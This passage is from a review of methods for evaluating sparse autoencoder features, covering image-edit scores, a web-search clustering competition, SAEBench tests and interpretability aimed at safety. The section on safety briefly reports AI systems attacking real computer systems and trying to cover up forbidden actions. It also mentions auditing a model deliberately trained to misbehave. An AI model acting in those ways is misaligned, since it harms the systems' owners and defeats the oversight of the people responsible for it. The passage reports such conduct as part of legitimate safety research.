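Suppose 100 edits change birds' breasts from solid to spotted. The features for "spotted" are active on 10 of the original images and 60 of the edited ones, so Δ_add is 0.5. The features for "solid" are active on 70 of the originals and 40 of the edited images, so Δ_rem is −0.3 and the TAPAScore is 0.8. A perfect score is 2 on the bird pairs but 1 on COCO, where the edits add nothing and Δ_add is set to 0, so scores on the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

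A feature that is always active or never active gets a TAPAScore of 0. In Klotz and colleagues' checks, an untrained SAE and random activations also scored close to 0. The tennis feature would score poorly too, since a photograph with the ball removed still shows the court and the players.

The score also depends on recall. If the matched features detect an object in only 60% of the original scenes, they can switch off in at most 60% of the pairs, however well they respond when they do detect it. An evaluator could separate recall from responsiveness by also reporting the score on only the pairs where the features were active in the original scene.

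### Where overlap and response diverge

The table shows how the two measures changed as SAEs trained on CLIP's image representations grew from 128 to 4,096 features. Overlap is the matching score for groups of up to three features, minus the score of an untrained SAE.

| | Overlap with labels | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, TopK | Rises until 2,048 features, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
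| Birds, BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Closely follows overlap |
| Birds, Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Closely follows overlap |
| Birds, JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises | Roughly stable |
| COCO, Matryoshka | Rises, then levels off | Rises until 2,048, then levels off |
| COCO, the other three types | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then falls |

The TopK result on birds shows most clearly that overlap can mislead. Someone choosing an SAE by overlap would pick the one with 2,048 features, although a much smaller one responds better when the attribute itself changes. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the larger TopK SAEs match the labels better without encoding the attributes.

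The features of a larger SAE might be responding to species instead. An SAE with 2,048 features has enough to give each of the 200 species in CUB its own, which an SAE with 128 doesn't. Suppose five equally common species have spotted breasts, and three features each respond to one of those species. Together they detect spotted breasts with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so their F1 is 0.75. Painting spots on the breast of some other bird doesn't change its species, so none of the three would respond. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the problem was worst for TopK.

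On COCO, narrower features could cause the same divergence between F1 and TAPAScore by lowering recall. If a group's precision rises from 0.5 to 1 while its recall falls from 0.6 to 0.5, its F1 improves from 0.55 to 0.67, but the highest TAPAScore it can reach falls from about 0.6 to 0.5.

Klotz and colleagues also calculated the correlation between overlap and response across SAEs of different types and sizes. On birds it was positive for every matching method, and highest for the version of their procedure that favours precision. On COCO it was close to zero for their procedure and negative for one-to-one matching. Each calculation used only 24 SAEs, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The COCO result therefore doesn't rule out a modest relationship, but it does show that overlap is a poor substitute for the test with edited images.

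They recommend moderate sizes as the best compromise. That fits most of the CLIP results, but the decline was milder for SAEs trained on the other image model, DINOv2, where Matryoshka SAEs responded best to edited birds at the largest sizes. The best size therefore seems to depend on the image model as well as the type of SAE.

The edits are imperfect. Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to flag doubtful pairs and reviewed the flagged ones. When they later judged a mixed sample without knowing which pairs had been flagged, they rejected 21% of the flagged bird pairs and 11% of the unflagged ones. They had never reviewed most of the unflagged bird pairs, so roughly a tenth of those are probably faulty. For COCO, people checked every pair in the final set. Faulty edits would tend to lower the scores of all the SAEs, so they are unlikely to explain why the larger ones did worse.

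Klotz and colleagues also measured how often features switched on or off when the edit wasn't supposed to touch their matched attributes. This happened in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on birds. They consider this low, but 21% is a lot for an edit meant to change a single attribute. Some of the changes may come from Flux2 redrawing the rest of the picture. Passing photographs through Flux2 without asking for any change would show how many.

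### Sorting web searches by meaning

Linguists also tried judging induced senses by what people could do with them. In 2013, Navigli and Vannella organised a competition, SemEval-2013 Task 11, in which programs had to sort web search results by meaning. *Duluth* (Pedersen, 2013) describes the test data as 100 potentially ambiguous queries with the top 64 Google results for each. The programs worked from extracts of about 25 words. With the results sorted, someone who searches for an ambiguous name could go straight to the group about the right person or place.

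The organisers scored the groups with several measures of clustering, including an F1 score and the adjusted Rand index. They also used two measures of search quality, S-recall and S-precision, which measure how quickly a reader going down a ranked list finds the different meanings. Pedersen's programs didn't rank the results within each group, so he couldn't use those two. He compared his programs with random groupings on the clustering measures. The table shows some of his results as percentages. It includes paired F-score, which wasn't an official measure but which he added for comparison with the 2010 competition.

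| | Groups per query | Official F1 | Adjusted Rand index | Paired F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen's system 7 | 3.0 | 58.8 | 6.8 | 45.9 |
| Pedersen's system 9 | 3.3 | 57.0 | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| Up to 2 random groups | 2.0 | 54.9 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Up to 50 random groups | 35.9 | 76.2 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| One group for all results | 1 | 54.4 | 0 | 54.1 |

The random program with up to 50 groups would have won the competition on F1. Although the organisers had chosen a practical task, this F1, one of their main scores, still measured purity. It rewarded programs for making many tiny groups, as V-measure had three years earlier. A person using the random program would have to look through 36 groups to navigate 64 results.

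Pedersen also objected to the adjusted Rand index because it gives random groups and a single group about the same score, near zero. This is convenient for comparing how well programs identify meanings, since both groupings contain equally little information about meaning. But his objection is reasonable for a search engine, where a single group leaves the user with the ordinary list of results, while random groups scatter related pages and make the list harder to use.

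The competition also gave some evidence that a program learns better from a small sample of relevant text than from a large sample of less relevant text. System 7, which used only the 64 extracts for each query, or about 1,600 words, did better on all three measures in the table than system 9, which used 3.6 million words of newswire.

### Removing and separating concepts in language models

Besides observing a feature's response, evaluators can switch the feature off in the language model and measure the effect. *SAEBench* includes two tests of this kind, both adapted from earlier work by Samuel Marks and others. The paper applies its full set of tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven types.

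Spurious correlation removal tests whether an evaluator can remove one concept. It starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which everyone in one profession is a man and everyone in another is a woman. The classifier learns a mixture of profession and gender. The evaluator finds the features most closely associated with gender, switches them off, and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. If gender is spread over many other features, the bias will remain.

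Targeted probe perturbation tests whether an evaluator can separate several concepts. It uses one classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. The evaluator switches off the features most important for one class and measures how much worse each classifier performs. The score is high if only the classifier for that class gets worse.

*SAEBench* switches features off completely because strengthening or weakening a few of them can be too easy a test. Changing a few influential features may be enough to change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread across many others. Removing the concept requires finding nearly all the features that carry it.

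Matryoshka SAEs did best on both tests at the usual levels of sparsity. They also generally got better at removing a concept as they grew, while most of the other designs got worse. *SAEBench* suggests the others got worse because larger SAEs split concepts into more pieces. The decline remained when the researchers varied how many features they switched off, which counts against the simpler explanation that 20 features are a smaller share of a larger SAE. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs were no longer better at removing concepts, possibly because a model that small represents professions and gender less clearly.

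These language-model results look like what Klotz and colleagues found with images. But the two tests are unreliable. In the audit that found their scores could fall as an SAE trained, Chanin also measured how much the scores vary between runs on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Chanin then used artificial data with known features to measure how well the scores track an SAE's quality, defined as the average similarity between its directions and the true ones.

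| | Features switched off | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a concept | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| Removing a concept | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Separating concepts | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |
| Editing one fact | – | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not tested |

When 500 features were switched off, better SAEs tended to score lower on removing a concept. This may be because a good SAE represents gender with very few features, so most of the 500 are unrelated to gender, and switching them off destroys information the classifier needs. The same problem might also explain why a perfect SAE did worse than some trained ones with only ten features switched off. Letting the evaluator stop switching off features once the concept is gone would avoid penalising an SAE for representing it with few features.

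A control weakens the evidence from the correlation of 0.60 for separating concepts. The SAEs had room for only a quarter of the true features, so they were not expected to have learned the rare ones. When Chanin repeated the test on those rare features, the correlation should have been close to zero, but it was 0.71. With ten features switched off, the test had no correlation with quality on the features that the SAEs should have learned, but a correlation of 0.42 on the control features.

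The fact-editing test described earlier performed better. It was one of the few measures that could distinguish variants of the same kind of SAE, although Chanin couldn't check it on artificial data, which contains no facts to edit. Matryoshka SAEs also did well on that test and on absorption, so the evidence for them doesn't come only from the two unreliable tests. There is weaker evidence that larger SAEs of other types are worse at removing concepts. *SAEBench* based that claim mainly on switching off 20 features. When Chanin tested switching off ten, the correlation between the test's scores and SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 depending on how he constructed the artificial data.

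*SAEBench* also has a test of unlearning, in which the evaluator suppresses features that are active on biology texts and checks whether the model gets worse at answering questions about dangerous biology but not about other subjects. This is closer to a task somebody might want to carry out. But Gemma 2 2B answered well enough to be tested on only one of the available question sets, so we can conclude little from the result about unlearning in other subjects.

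### Judging the tools by safety work

Some laboratories now go further and judge interpretability by whether it solves a problem they already have. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this change at Anthropic. The team used to focus on breaking a model into interpretable components, hoping to fully understand its mechanisms. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

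Lindsey gives two practical reasons. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more of what the model is doing. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for measuring progress on concrete tasks connected to safety, and cites a case at Anthropic where adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

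One tool that takes the newer approach translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together to reconstruct activation vectors as accurately as possible. One copy writes a description of a vector, and the other rebuilds the vector from the description alone. Like an SAE, the tool learns without labels, but it has no fixed set of features to compare with an inventory.

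Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on an auditing task, in which AI agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is good evidence that the tool's descriptions contain useful information, but it doesn't show that any particular description is true, since the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and never directly rewards honesty or clarity. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods when they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A description can help an investigator find the right answer and still be wrong in its details, just as a sense group can help someone search the web without matching a dictionary.

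### Does a useful feature need to match a human concept?

A feature may not need to match a human concept to be useful. A model has no obvious reason to organise information the way people do. Some features that match nothing on a list of human concepts may still be important in the model's computation, as Klotz and colleagues suspect of their own unmatched features. If a lie detector built on such a feature caught nearly every lie in a good test, it would be odd to reject it because the feature has no name.

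The usual reply is that people have to understand a feature to oversee its use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts that AI systems can be capable without anyone understanding their mechanisms, but argues that understanding them would allow better control and monitoring once the systems are in use. For example, the tennis feature might detect balls very well in a collection of mostly tennis photographs. Someone who knows that it responds to tennis can predict that it will fail at a football match, which they couldn't predict from its accuracy alone.

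This reply supports a weaker requirement than a strict match with a list. People can learn new concepts, so a feature for "birds over water" is understandable even if no annotator ever used that label. Overseers need a description that correctly predicts when the feature will be active and what will happen if they change it. They can test the description by editing inputs and intervening on the feature. Matching the feature to an existing concept is a convenient way to get a description, because people already know how to use the concept and may have labelled examples of it.

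The objection is also a problem for SAEs themselves, because simpler methods often do better on performance alone. *SAEBench* acknowledges that baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks. Chanin cites work by Wu and others in which steering a model with SAE features was less effective than writing a better prompt, or than using the difference between average activations with and without the concept. He also cites a negative result from Google DeepMind on a safety-related detection task. An engineer who has labelled examples of a known kind of deception would therefore probably do better to train a probe on them. An SAE is more useful when nobody has thought to label the problem yet, but then somebody has to understand the feature well enough to recognise what it detects.
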